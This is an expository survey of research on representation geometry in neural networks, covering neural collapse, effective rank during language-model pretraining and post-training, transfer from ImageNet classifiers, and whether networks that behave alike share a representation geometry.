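The 37% for accuracy seems to be 67 out of 180 comparisons, which would cover all 20 architectures on nine datasets. The geometric rule made a prediction in only 126 comparisons, and in those the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy did better in only 40, or 32%.

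Always choosing the weights with the *lower* ImageNet accuracy is a harder baseline for the rule to beat, since it would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The rule's advantage over this crude strategy comes entirely from Wide ResNet, the one architecture for which it predicted that v2 would do better. On the other hand, if the 37% does cover all 180 comparisons, v2 won exactly half of the 54 where the rule made no prediction. The rule would then have made no prediction where neither set of weights was better overall, which is some evidence that the geometry is informative.

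The 126 comparisons are also far from independent. Eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets, a single family of convolutional networks, so the score may largely reflect how one change of training recipe affected one family. The rule failed on the two largest vision transformers, with 1 of 9 correct for ViT-H and 4 of 9 for ViT-L. Their two sets of weights differ in another way, since one keeps its pretrained layers fixed and adds a linear classifier for ImageNet, while the other has all its layers fine-tuned on ImageNet. Fine-tuning all the layers lowered the dimension in these models but often improved transfer.

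How closely the new task resembled ImageNet also seems to have mattered. The rule was right for 13 of the 14 architectures on flowers and 12 on cars, but only 4 on pets. ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog, so many of the pet classes were not really new, and the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy usually did better on them.

Besides the GLUE measures, NC1, numerical rank, the participation ratio and the average distance within classes were also good predictors, scoring between 62% and 76% alone or in pairs. The choice of weights matters less if users retrain the whole network instead of only a probe. When Chou and colleagues did this for flowers and cars, both sets of weights ended with similar accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster at the start.

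### When more compression goes with higher accuracy

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The paper compares 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from 13 families and defines compression as

$$C=\ln\frac{d_{\text{last}}}{d_{\text{first}}},$$

where d is the participation ratio of the activations in the last or first layer measured. A fall from 100 to 10 gives C = −2.3. The correlation between C and ImageNet accuracy was −0.65, so networks that compressed more were more accurate. Controlling for the number of parameters strengthened it to −0.71.

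However, accuracy also rose with the dimension of the last layer (correlation 0.50, or 0.67 after controlling for size). Both results can be true if the more accurate networks have a much higher dimension in the first layer. For example, a network whose dimension falls from 400 to 40 compresses more than one whose dimension falls from 50 to 20, but its last layer has twice the dimension. So a network that compresses more in Yadav's sense doesn't necessarily have a lower-dimensional last layer.

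Yadav also measures the cloud of all images together, while Chou and colleagues measure the variation within classes. If neural collapse reduced each of 1,000 classes to its own corner of a simplex, the variation within each class would vanish, but the class means would spread equally in 999 directions and the participation ratio of the whole cloud would be 999. A high participation ratio in Yadav's data could therefore come from well-spaced classes.

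This would also explain why the correlation changes sign in another of Yadav's experiments, on eight language models fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. Models with a lower final dimension were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.96 between dimension and accuracy. Two collapsed classes span only one direction, and the most accurate model had a dimension of 1.27.

### What adding noise and removing directions can show

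Yadav argues that the relation between geometry and accuracy is causal, and tests this in three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Adding noise to the last hidden layer raised its participation ratio and lowered accuracy. Across the three networks and seven noise levels, the two changes correlated at −0.94.

The noise could have raised the dimension and lowered the accuracy separately. Random noise spreads activations in every direction, which raises the participation ratio, and it also pushes some of them across the boundaries between classes. In ResNet18, the dimension rose from 9.8 to 228.8, but accuracy fell by 1.5 points. In DenseNet121, accuracy fell by 75.7 points at the same noise level. Yadav attributes this larger drop to DenseNet121's dense connections, but those connections come before the layer that received the noise. The same noise does more damage where activations are smaller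 or lie closer to a boundary, which could explain the difference between the networks without involving dimension.

A cleaner experiment would change the representation's effective dimension without changing the output. ResNet18's last hidden layer has 512 dimensions, but its ten logits depend on at most ten directions. Adding noise only in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 502, could raise the participation ratio without changing any predictions. So a higher effective dimension in this layer does not by itself reduce accuracy on the familiar classes.

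The other intervention removed directions. Yadav projected the activations onto their principal components and kept only those with the most variance:

| Share of variance kept in ResNet18 | Components | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 16 | −0.02 points |
| 90% | 9 | −0.05 points |
| 80% | 8 | −3.02 points |

This is good evidence that the classifier doesn't need most of its directions. The sharp drop between nine components and eight is also expected under neural collapse, since the means of ten classes span nine directions. Yadav presents the projection as an improvement in geometry, but accuracy only stayed the same. The test also used the classes the network was trained on, so the discarded directions could still help a probe distinguish new classes, as they did before the tunnel in the experiments by Masarczyk and colleagues.

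### Accurate on old classes, poor on new ones

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the test data. Yadav relates geometry to accuracy on the classes used in training. So do theories that assume test data resemble training data, such as the one in *Representation Gap* (Perera, Alves dos Santos and colleagues, 2026). Chou and colleagues relate geometry to accuracy on classes that the network has never had to separate. Variation within a class mostly makes that class harder to recognise, but it may be the only thing that distinguishes two new classes.

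In RegNet_Y 800MF, moving from the v1 to the v2 weights lowers the effective dimension from 11.3 to 9.4 and raises ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points, but lowers accuracy on cars by 9.5 points. In Wide ResNet, however, the v2 weights have a higher dimension than v1, are more accurate on ImageNet and transfer better to eight of the nine datasets. A network can therefore become more accurate on the classes it was trained on without losing the variation that helps with others.

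## Do language models collapse, and what changes in their behaviour when the geometry changes?

A language model is also a classifier, with each token in its vocabulary as a class. At each position in a text it predicts the next token, so the examples of the class "cup" are all the contexts that come just before "cup". Complete neural collapse would give all of those contexts the same activation, but language models only partly collapse. The effective rank of their representations also falls, rises and falls again during training, and researchers have tried to match these phases to changes in what the models can do.

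### Why next-token prediction resists collapse

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which classifiers normally collapse. Language models meet none of them:

- **Few classes.** A simplex of class means fits in d dimensions only if there are at most d + 1 classes. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, and the 8B model has 4,096 dimensions.
- **Classes of equal size.** In TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, a token occurs 16,000 times on average, but the standard deviation is over 32,000.
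- **Long training.** Image classifiers collapse after they have stopped making mistakes on the training set. Most language models see their training text only a few times and never reach that point.
- **One right answer per input.** More than half of the sequences in TinyStories begin "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of those continue with a comma.

The last condition matters even with unlimited dimensions and training time. An activation depends only on the text so far, so the best prediction a model can make after "Once upon a time" is a 75% probability of a comma. In another context, the best prediction might be 99%. Both contexts belong to the comma's class, but if collapse gave them the same activation, the model would have to give the comma the same probability in both, which would make its predictions worse.

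However, a long context almost never occurs twice in the training data, so nearly every context has exactly one recorded continuation, and the unconstrained features model predicts full collapse after all. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested this case by training small transformers on three artificial languages in which every context had a single right answer. In the simplest language, each input consisted of an identification number, a shade such as dark red and a shape such as a small circle, and the answer was one of eight labels such as "red circle". The label for red circles was no more closely related to the label for red squares than to any other label.

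Early in training, by epoch 30, inputs that shared a colour or shape had more similar activations than inputs that shared neither. By epoch 10,000 this structure had faded in the largest model, and its activations were approaching an evenly spaced arrangement that reflects only the label. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the meaningful structure is temporary when each context has one answer. To lose this structure, a model would need enough capacity and thousands of passes through the data, and real language models are trained with far fewer passes.

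### Partial collapse in 230 small models

Wu and Papyan ran the first large test of neural collapse in language models by training 230 models on TinyStories for up to ten epochs. The models had 3.4 million to 205 million parameters and layers 64 to 1,024 dimensions wide. Larger and longer-trained models had less spread within each class relative to the distance between classes. Their class means were also distributed more evenly over a sphere, which is the closest arrangement to a simplex when there are too many classes to form one. The class with the nearest mean more often matched the model's prediction. However, each token's weights did not come to point in the same direction as its class mean, so one of the four properties of neural collapse did not develop.

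The models closer to collapse also predicted new stories better, but they were mostly the larger ones. To separate the effect of collapse from that of size, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. Even spacing of the class means and agreement with the nearest mean each accounted for about 49% of the variation in validation loss. The spread within classes accounted for only 19%, with a p-value of 0.0485. They tested seven measures, so one would expect a result that weak to occur by chance fairly often. The stronger correlations are harder to dismiss as chance, but they come from a single small architecture trained for one epoch.

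Wu and Papyan's score for within-class spread also weakens the evidence for a trend with size. They divided the usual score by an extra squared distance between class means, to emphasise pairs of tokens that are easily confused. The extra division gives the score units, the same problem that produced a false trend in the earlier version of Abrahao's paper. They found that the class means get longer as models get wider, so some of the improvement with width may come from this division.

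### Where the variance goes

Abrahao avoids the problem by dividing the variance into three shares, which have no units. For every token c, take the n_c contexts that come before it, and let μ_c be their mean activation and σ_c² their variance. Then group the tokens into categories by k-means, and let m_k be the mean of category k, N_k its number of contexts and μ the overall mean. The total variance, multiplied by the number of contexts, is exactly

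$$\underbrace{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2}_{\text{context}}+\underbrace{\sum_c n_c\,\|\mu_c-m_{k(c)}\|^2}_{\text{token identity}}+\underbrace{\sum_k N_k\,\|m_k-\mu\|^2}_{\text{category}}.$$

A made-up example with activations of one number each shows how this works:

| Next token | Activations in two contexts | Token mean | Category mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0, 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Tuesday | 2, 8 | 5 | 4 |
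| red | −8, −2 | −5 | −4 |
| blue | −6, 0 | −3 | −4 |

The total variance is 26, the sum of three squared distances. Each activation is 3 away from its token's mean, which contributes 9. Each token's mean is 1 away from its category's mean, which contributes 1. Each category's mean is 4 away from zero, which contributes 16. Category therefore accounts for 62% of the variance and context for 35%.

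In real language models, context accounts for by far the largest share of the variance. Abrahao measured the next-to-last layer of 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, context accounted for 79% to 91% of the variance, token identity for 4% to 11% and category for 4% to 12%. The exception was GPT-2 XL, whose category means lie nearly on one line. In that model, context accounted for 69% and category for 28%. The shares hardly changed with about 25,000 tokens instead of about 500, and they showed no consistent trend with model size.

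Abrahao argues that the spread within a token's class stores information about the context, and that the training text determines how much spread there is. If the spread were unfinished collapse instead, one might expect larger models to have less of it. The loss gives some support for Abrahao's view. In the four models he checked, with ten categories, about 60% of the cross-entropy came from choosing a token within its category and 40% from choosing the category. But a large context share isn't evidence of stored information by itself, because in OLMo-2 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, it was 98.8% before training began.

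### A floor under the spread

Abrahao also proved that some spread is unavoidable when context matters. Take a category with two tokens, "cup" and "glass", and let q be the probability that the model gives to "cup" when it has to choose between them. With a linear output layer, q depends on the activation only through its dot product with u, the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. Let q̄ be the average of q over contexts, and R an upper limit on the length of u. Let I be the conditional information, which measures how far q typically departs from q̄ (it is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them). The variance D of the activations in the category then satisfies

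$$D \;\ge\; \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I.$$

The proof has three steps. First, if the context carries information about the choice, the variance of q is at least q̄(1 − q̄)I. Second, the function that turns a logit into a probability has a slope of at most 1/4, so the variance of the logit is at least 16 times that of q. Third, the logit is the dot product of the activations with a vector no longer than R, so its variance is at most R² times the variance of the activations.

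Suppose q is 0.9 in half the contexts and 0.1 in the other half. Then q̄ is 0.5 and I is 0.37, so for R = 1 the floor is about 1.5. The logits have to be 2.2 and −2.2, which requires a variance of at least 4.8, so the floor is correct but loose. If every context had the same activation, D would be zero and q could not vary at all. A model that uses context to choose between two tokens therefore can't collapse their category to a point.

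This result rules out less than the title of Abrahao's paper, *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, may suggest. All the contexts for "cup" could share one point and all those for "glass" another, and the category would still have enough spread to satisfy the inequality. The ambiguity described above prevents this, because a model has to give "cup" different probabilities in different contexts. The floor also falls as R grows. In the same example with R = 10, it is 0.015, which excludes a spread of zero but does not explain why the context share is 80% rather than 8%.

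For categories with more than two tokens, the floor is a conjecture. Abrahao expects the constant to shrink roughly with the square of the number of tokens, which would make the floor 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker for a category of 500. He therefore checked the proved two-token version on 286 pairs of tokens in four models. The logit variance was above the floor every time, as the proof guarantees, and the median was 21 times the floor.

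The more informative tests compare whole categories. In categories where the choice of token depends heavily on context, the mean activations of different tokens lay further apart. This correlation was positive in all 16 combinations of model and grouping, and between 0.58 and 0.85 for groupings with more than ten categories. The total variance of a category, which is the quantity the theorem bounds, showed no consistent relation to this dependence on context. Abrahao also grouped tokens by part of speech, so that categories matched across models, and found that the information estimated from one model predicted the spread in another, with a median correlation of 0.76. This makes it unlikely that the result only restates one model's geometry. The evidence is still correlational, because he did not change the information in the text and retrain the models.

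### Categories form early, fade and partly return

The shares change a lot during training. In the Pythia models, whose developers published many intermediate checkpoints, the category share stayed near 3% for the first 16 steps and rose abruptly between steps 32 and 64. It peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps, then fell, reaching about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000. It then rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes that Abrahao could use, but rose only slightly in the largest model and kept falling in Pythia-1B.

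He then fixed four criteria in advance and repeated the measurement on OLMo-2 1B:

| Tokens of training | Category share |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| 1 billion | 20.1% |
| 21 billion | 8.3% |
| 1.3 trillion | 12.4% |
| 4 trillion | 10.8% |

The results met three of the four criteria, including the early peak and the partial recovery. The fourth was not met because a standard collapse score worsened by a factor of 1.21 after its early best, below the required 1.3.

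Grouping by part of speech, which doesn't depend on any checkpoint, gave the same pattern in OLMo-2, with the category share peaking at 12.8%, falling to 5.0% and recovering to 8.4%. This check matters because Abrahao formed the original categories from the final checkpoint, using k-means to make the category share as large as possible there, which could have built in the recovery. So the artificial languages of Zhao and colleagues reproduce the early rise of meaningful structure in real models, but not its later fall and recovery.

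### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues followed effective rank instead of categories. At each checkpoint they ran about 15,000 web texts through the model, took the last token's activation in the last layer, and computed RankMe and the decay exponent of the eigenvalues. The training loss fell steadily, but effective rank went down, up and down again. They found this pattern in OLMo and Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, and they named the phases as follows:

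| Phase | Effective rank | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "Warmup" | Falls quickly | Repetitive text that ignores the context |
| "Entropy-seeking" | Rises two- to threefold | Predictions increasingly match the statistics of short phrases |
| "Compression-seeking" | Falls again, as variance concentrates in the leading directions | Accuracy on factual questions climbs |

The evidence for the first row is a handful of outputs. At step 1,000, OLMo-2 7B repeated itself regardless of the prompt, while much later checkpoints wrote coherently.

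To measure memorisation in the second phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's probabilities with those of an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and counts what came next there. On questions from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, that stretch was five tokens or shorter in 89% of cases, so agreement with the ∞-gram model mostly reflects knowledge of short phrases. Agreement rose while effective rank was rising and peaked near the end of that phase.

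Accuracy on TriviaQA rose mostly afterwards, when the agreement had levelled off. Li and colleagues interpret this as learning to combine information across a longer context. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy improved both in the phase when effective rank rose and in the phase when it fell. Over whole training runs, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank ranged from −0.62 to −0.89. However, both change with training time, and almost anything else that declines during training would also correlate with accuracy.

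Other groups have since reproduced parts of the pattern with different measures. Song, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the participation ratio of the token activations within a single document in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. The ratio fell and then rose during the training of Pythia-1.4B, which they compare to the early phases of effective rank. They also compared eight trained models with 156 networks whose transformer blocks had random weights. In most of the random networks, the activations drifted with depth either towards very few directions or towards something like noise, depending on the size of the weights. In the trained models, the activations settled at around 117 directions, although the layers had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions.

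The dimension of Pythia-1.4B's activations entered the range typical of trained models quite suddenly, between steps 256 and 512. But in the deep layers it had also been in that range at step 0, before any training, so a dimension in this range doesn't show that a model has been trained. Song and colleagues could tell the two states apart only by following how the activations moved from layer to layer.

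*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports effective rank in models trained to predict time series. In a model with random starting weights, the representation collapsed and then expanded. A model that had already learned language started with a compressed representation and appeared to skip the collapse. This fits the idea that the collapse comes from learning from scratch, not from learning language in particular.

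The agreement is weaker for compression. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) estimated how much information the activations carry about the input and the output. A 7B model first gained information about the output and then lost information about the input, which looks like expansion followed by compression. A 1B model behaved differently, whereas Li and colleagues found their phases in much smaller models. The two results don't contradict each other, because losing information is different from losing effective rank, but they show that "compression" depends on what one measures.

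### A toy model of the phases

Li and colleagues looked for a cause in a model simple enough to analyse. One matrix maps each input to an activation, and a second maps the activation to logits. The model is trained with cross-entropy loss. All three phases appeared under two conditions that language models also meet: some classes were more common than others, and the activation had fewer dimensions than there were classes.

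The common classes separate first, because they contribute most to the gradient. The representation then expands as predictions for them become more confident. Rare classes separate last, and since no dimensions are free by then, they have to share directions that are already in use. If σ is the size of the representation along one direction (a singular value), its growth follows

$$\left|\frac{d\sigma}{dt}\right| \propto \sigma,$$

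so directions that are already strong tend to change most.

"Compression" here means a fall in effective rank, which can happen even as activations grow. Suppose the singular values of two directions grow from 2 and 1 to 6 and 1.5. The stronger direction's share of the variance rises from 80% to 94%, and effective rank falls from 1.65 to 1.25. If both had grown by the same percentage, effective rank would not have changed. The growth rule can therefore produce the last phase only if the stronger direction grows by a larger percentage, as it does once the rare classes have to reuse it.

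Li and colleagues ran controls that each removed one condition. With equally common classes, effective rank kept rising and never fell again. The same happened with four classes in three dimensions, which is just enough room for a simplex. When they replaced cross-entropy with squared error, effective rank rose quickly and levelled off. In the toy model, skewed frequencies, a shortage of dimensions and cross-entropy are therefore all necessary for the final compression. It is less certain that they also cause it in a transformer, because the toy model is linear and its inputs are chosen so that learning about one doesn't affect the others. Training small language models on text with artificially equal token frequencies could test the explanation.

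### Which directions a finished model uses

Li and colleagues' deletion experiment, described earlier, shows that a compressed model need not rely mainly on its leading directions. In Pythia-1B, keeping only the ten directions with the most variance cut SciQ accuracy from 83.8% to 22.5%, while removing those ten did not reduce accuracy.

By contrast, Yadav's ResNet18, an image classifier, needed only nine components for its ten classes. A language model has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens and many degrees of certainty about each, which it can't fit into so few directions. The deletions do not show that the fall in effective rank during training improved the model's answers, because Li and colleagues never tested what would happen if they prevented the fall.

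### Effective rank after pretraining

Developers usually train a base model further to make it useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference tuning, it learns to make a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, it writes its own solutions to problems, such as mathematics problems, and a program rewards the correct ones.

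Li and colleagues measured effective rank during all three stages of post-training in Tülu 3.1, an 8B model built on Llama 3.1. It rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning and fell steadily during reinforcement learning. They point out that the preference-tuning loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with one negative example, which would explain why preference tuning spreads activations out. Because the three stages followed one another in a single model, the order of training could also have affected the result.

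To see what reinforcement learning did to behaviour, they used a score called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model makes N attempts and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the N are all wrong. The score favours reliability when k is small and variety when k is large. For example, a model that solves each of ten problems in 2% of its attempts has a pass@16 of 28% and a pass@256 of 99%. A model that solves six of those problems half the time and never solves the other four scores 60% on both.

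Tülu changed in the same direction on a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, it did better than its starting model at pass@16 but worse at pass@256. Li and colleagues, who describe their findings as primarily correlational, suggest that a higher effective rank makes it easier to search for solutions. But reinforcement learning also makes a model more likely to give the answers it already gives most often, which would reduce variety whether or not the rank mattered.

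They ran supervised fine-tuning on successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, using a set of conversations published by Anthropic. Checkpoints with more pretraining ended with a lower loss on held-out conversations from the same set, but did no better, or slightly worse, on a different set of instructions and answers. These checkpoints also had higher effective rank, so the experiment can't separate the effect of higher rank from that of the extra pretraining.

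Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. *Capsule Lens* (2026) describes one group of studies in which it only sharpens the choice among solutions the base model could already produce, and another in which longer training leads to new abilities. Nearly all of these studies examine only outputs. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compared activations and found that supervised fine-tuning moved behaviour-related structures further from the base model than reinforcement learning did. When reinforcement learning started from a fine-tuned model, these structures mostly stayed near where fine-tuning had left them. This fits the view that reinforcement learning works largely with what the model already has, although distance from the base model is a different quantity from effective rank.

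### Rewarding a higher rank

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, came closer to a causal test by making effective rank part of the reward. They gave each correct solution a bonus of up to 50% if its rank stayed high. They measured rank within a single solution, in windows of 64 tokens, whereas Li and colleagues measured it across many texts. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced solutions with a lower rank than this method did.

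Their full method also had an earlier stage, a "cold start" of supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 correct solutions. To produce these, they took a failed attempt by the model, a 4B version of Qwen3, and had a weaker model propose ways to continue. They inserted the proposal whose activation lay furthest outside the main directions of Qwen's own continuations, let Qwen finish, and kept the result if it was right. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

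| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with rank bonus | 45.6% |
| Cold start only | 46.1% |
| Cold start, then reinforcement learning | 49.0% |
| Cold start, then reinforcement learning with rank bonus | 49.8% |

The table gives little support to the rank bonus, although Wang and colleagues conclude that both the bonus and the cold start are indispensable. Without the cold start, the bonus slightly lowered accuracy. After the cold start, it added 0.8 points, mostly from one more problem solved on the 30-problem AIME 2024 contest. When they retrained the full version with other random seeds, its score on that contest also varied by one problem.

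The cold start, which used solutions chosen by a geometric criterion, helped more. But none of the six versions was trained on correct solutions chosen in some other way, so the benefit may have come from training on 10,000 more correct answers. The full method also beat ordinary reinforcement learning on pass@k at every k up to 32, reaching 89.1% on AIME 2024 at k = 32. This comparison has the same problem, because the two models differed in both the cold start and the bonus.

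## Do networks that behave alike share a geometry?

If behaviour determined geometry, two networks with the same outputs would arrange their inputs in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose something close to this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that large models converge on one way of representing the world as they become more capable, even when they train on different kinds of data. By contrast, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, present pairs of small networks that draw the same picture but compute it very differently. The two claims don't strictly conflict, because the first concerns large models trained on many tasks and the second concerns networks trained on one picture.

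### Three networks with one function

Suppose a network receives two numbers and has to output both. The first represents the animal (1 for a cat, −1 for a dog) and the second represents the setting (1 for indoors, −1 for outdoors). Each network below multiplies the two numbers by its first pair of weights to get an activation, then multiplies the activation by its second pair to get the output.

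| Network | First weights | Second weights | Indoor cat's activation | Distance to outdoor cat | Distance to indoor dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.5, 2 | 2, 0.5 | (0.5, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2, 0.5 | 0.5, 2 | (2, 0.5) | 1 | 4 |

All three give the right output for every input, but the indoor cat's nearest neighbour is the indoor dog in B and the outdoor cat in C. In any two-layer linear network, the second set of weights can undo any invertible matrix applied to the activations. The same is true of the last layer of a language model.

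In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the full set of solutions for such networks and found that the activations can take almost any shape. In one solution, the activations for a set of items trace the outline of an elephant while the outputs stay correct. Conversely, changing only the second layer changes the function but not the activations.

They similarly moved the activations of 1,024 training images in a nonlinear network trained on MNIST digits to form a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any of those images. The outputs could still change, so this is weaker than the linear result. But other changes preserve a nonlinear network's function exactly, such as duplicating a hidden unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies.

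Some solutions are more robust to errors in the weights than others. If every weight in the table has a small random error of variance σ², the expected squared error of the output is about 4σ² for A but 8.5σ² for B and C. Errors in the input affect all three equally because they compute the same function. Braun and colleagues proved that, in two-layer linear networks, the solutions most robust to weight errors all have the same similarities between inputs, which depend only on the training data. By contrast, robustness to input noise and low error on new data do not determine the geometry.

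These results describe which solutions exist, but not which ones training finds. In simple, mostly linear models, *Learning the identity* (2026) found that the noise in stochastic gradient descent favours characteristic arrangements, whatever the starting weights. Networks that behave alike could therefore end up with similar geometry because of how they were trained, even though their outputs don't require it.

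### Scoring the similarity of two networks

To compare two networks, researchers run the same inputs through both and make a table, called a kernel, for each. The entry K_ij is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j. Both tables have one row per input, so they can be compared even if the networks' layers have different widths.

One popular score is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. After subtracting the mean activation in each network, it treats the two kernels K and L as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

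$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

Another score, mutual nearest neighbours, is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks, averaged over all inputs. Networks B and C compute the same function, but their CKA is 0.12 and their neighbour score for k = 1 is zero.

Huh and colleagues mostly used the neighbour score. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more visual tasks also had more similar sets of neighbouring photographs. The researchers then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Language models whose neighbours more closely matched a vision model's also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

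The highest score Huh and colleagues report between a vision model and a language model is about 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement. This means that, on average, the two models share fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. The score is still far above the 0.01 or so expected by chance with 1,024 image–caption pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

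They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. For one family of contrastive methods they also derive what the shared kernel would be. Up to a constant, the similarity of two observations a and b is

$$K(a,b) = \ln \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. Two things that occur together twice as often as chance would have a similarity of 0.69. If every event in the world had exactly one photograph and one caption, these probabilities would be the same for photographs and captions, and so would the kernels. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. In line with the theory, vision and language models agreed more when the captions were more detailed.

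### How much agreement is chance?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA can be high for unrelated networks. In a wide layer, a limited number of random activations are nearly at right angles to one another. Each kernel therefore has large numbers on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so any two such kernels look alike. For n independent Gaussian activations of width d in each network, CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096. Larger models are usually wider, so their scores would rise with size even if they had nothing in common. The chance level of the neighbour score, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width.

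Depth has a similar effect because researchers often report the best match over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold τ that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, and turn a raw score s into

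$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\Big(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\Big).$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after correction. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. The critique narrows the hypothesis more than it refutes it, because the corrected CKA correlation is still positive and the main results of Huh and colleagues already relied on neighbours.

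*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that this kind of comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. A difference between the scores could therefore come from the scale or the use of distances.

### Simple features dominate the scores

CKA also gives the most weight to the features that vary most, which may not be the ones the network uses most. In network B, the setting accounts for 94% of the variance, but the network outputs the animal just as accurately.

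Trained networks show the same imbalance. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a network trained to report two features of a list of binary numbers. The easy feature was a linear function of the inputs, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer read both in the same way. Yet the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in the layer before, and the hard one only about 5%.

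This makes networks that compute different functions look alike. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy ones.

This is partly because networks usually learn easy features first. When researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Another cause is that networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, one network might have a unit for "the first but not the second" and another for "the second but not the first". Both units are inactive when neither condition holds and when both do, so those two cases get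 the same activation. A second network might have units for "at least one" and "both", which separate those cases but give the same activation whichever single condition holds. Each network discards a distinction the other keeps, so no transformation can turn either representation into the other, even though both networks compute XOR.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which first reported these experiments, speculates that brains may have the same bias. If they do, a model could explain most of the variance in brain activity and still miss the most interesting signals.

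### Where vision networks and brains diverge

Huh and colleagues suggest that brains may be converging on the same representation as artificial networks. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault considers the evidence against this in vision. He notes that artificial networks explain only about half of the variance in the responses of neurons in high-level visual cortex, and that this share has hardly changed in ten years. Networks with more than about 70% accuracy on ImageNet even tend to explain less of the variance. Behaviour and representation can diverge here too. In one study, training on more data kept making networks behave more like people, while their match to neurons levelled off.

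Muzellec and Kar found in 2026 that predicting a network's units from neurons is harder than predicting neurons from units, which suggests that networks represent things the brain doesn't. Mineault suggests that some of these extra dimensions are brittle features that don't help generalisation. Consistent with this, networks trained to resist adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause errors, were easier to predict from neurons.

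Another study found that brains and networks share a small set of dimensions. Mineault reconciles the two findings by pointing out that this study's method mainly detects high-variance directions. Brains and networks could share those directions but differ in many others that each carry little variance.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues avoid similarity scores by using networks simple enough to inspect by eye. Their examples come from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture was generated by its own small network, which took a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and output the pixel's colour. Users chose their favourites from 15 pictures, and the site mutated and combined the networks behind them to make the next 15. One series of these choices led to a picture of a skull.

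The picture shows the network's output for every input in the grid, so two networks that produce the same skull behave the same way on all of them. Researchers can also see what each hidden unit does by colouring every pixel according to the unit's activation.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then gave this architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, its picture looked identical to the original.

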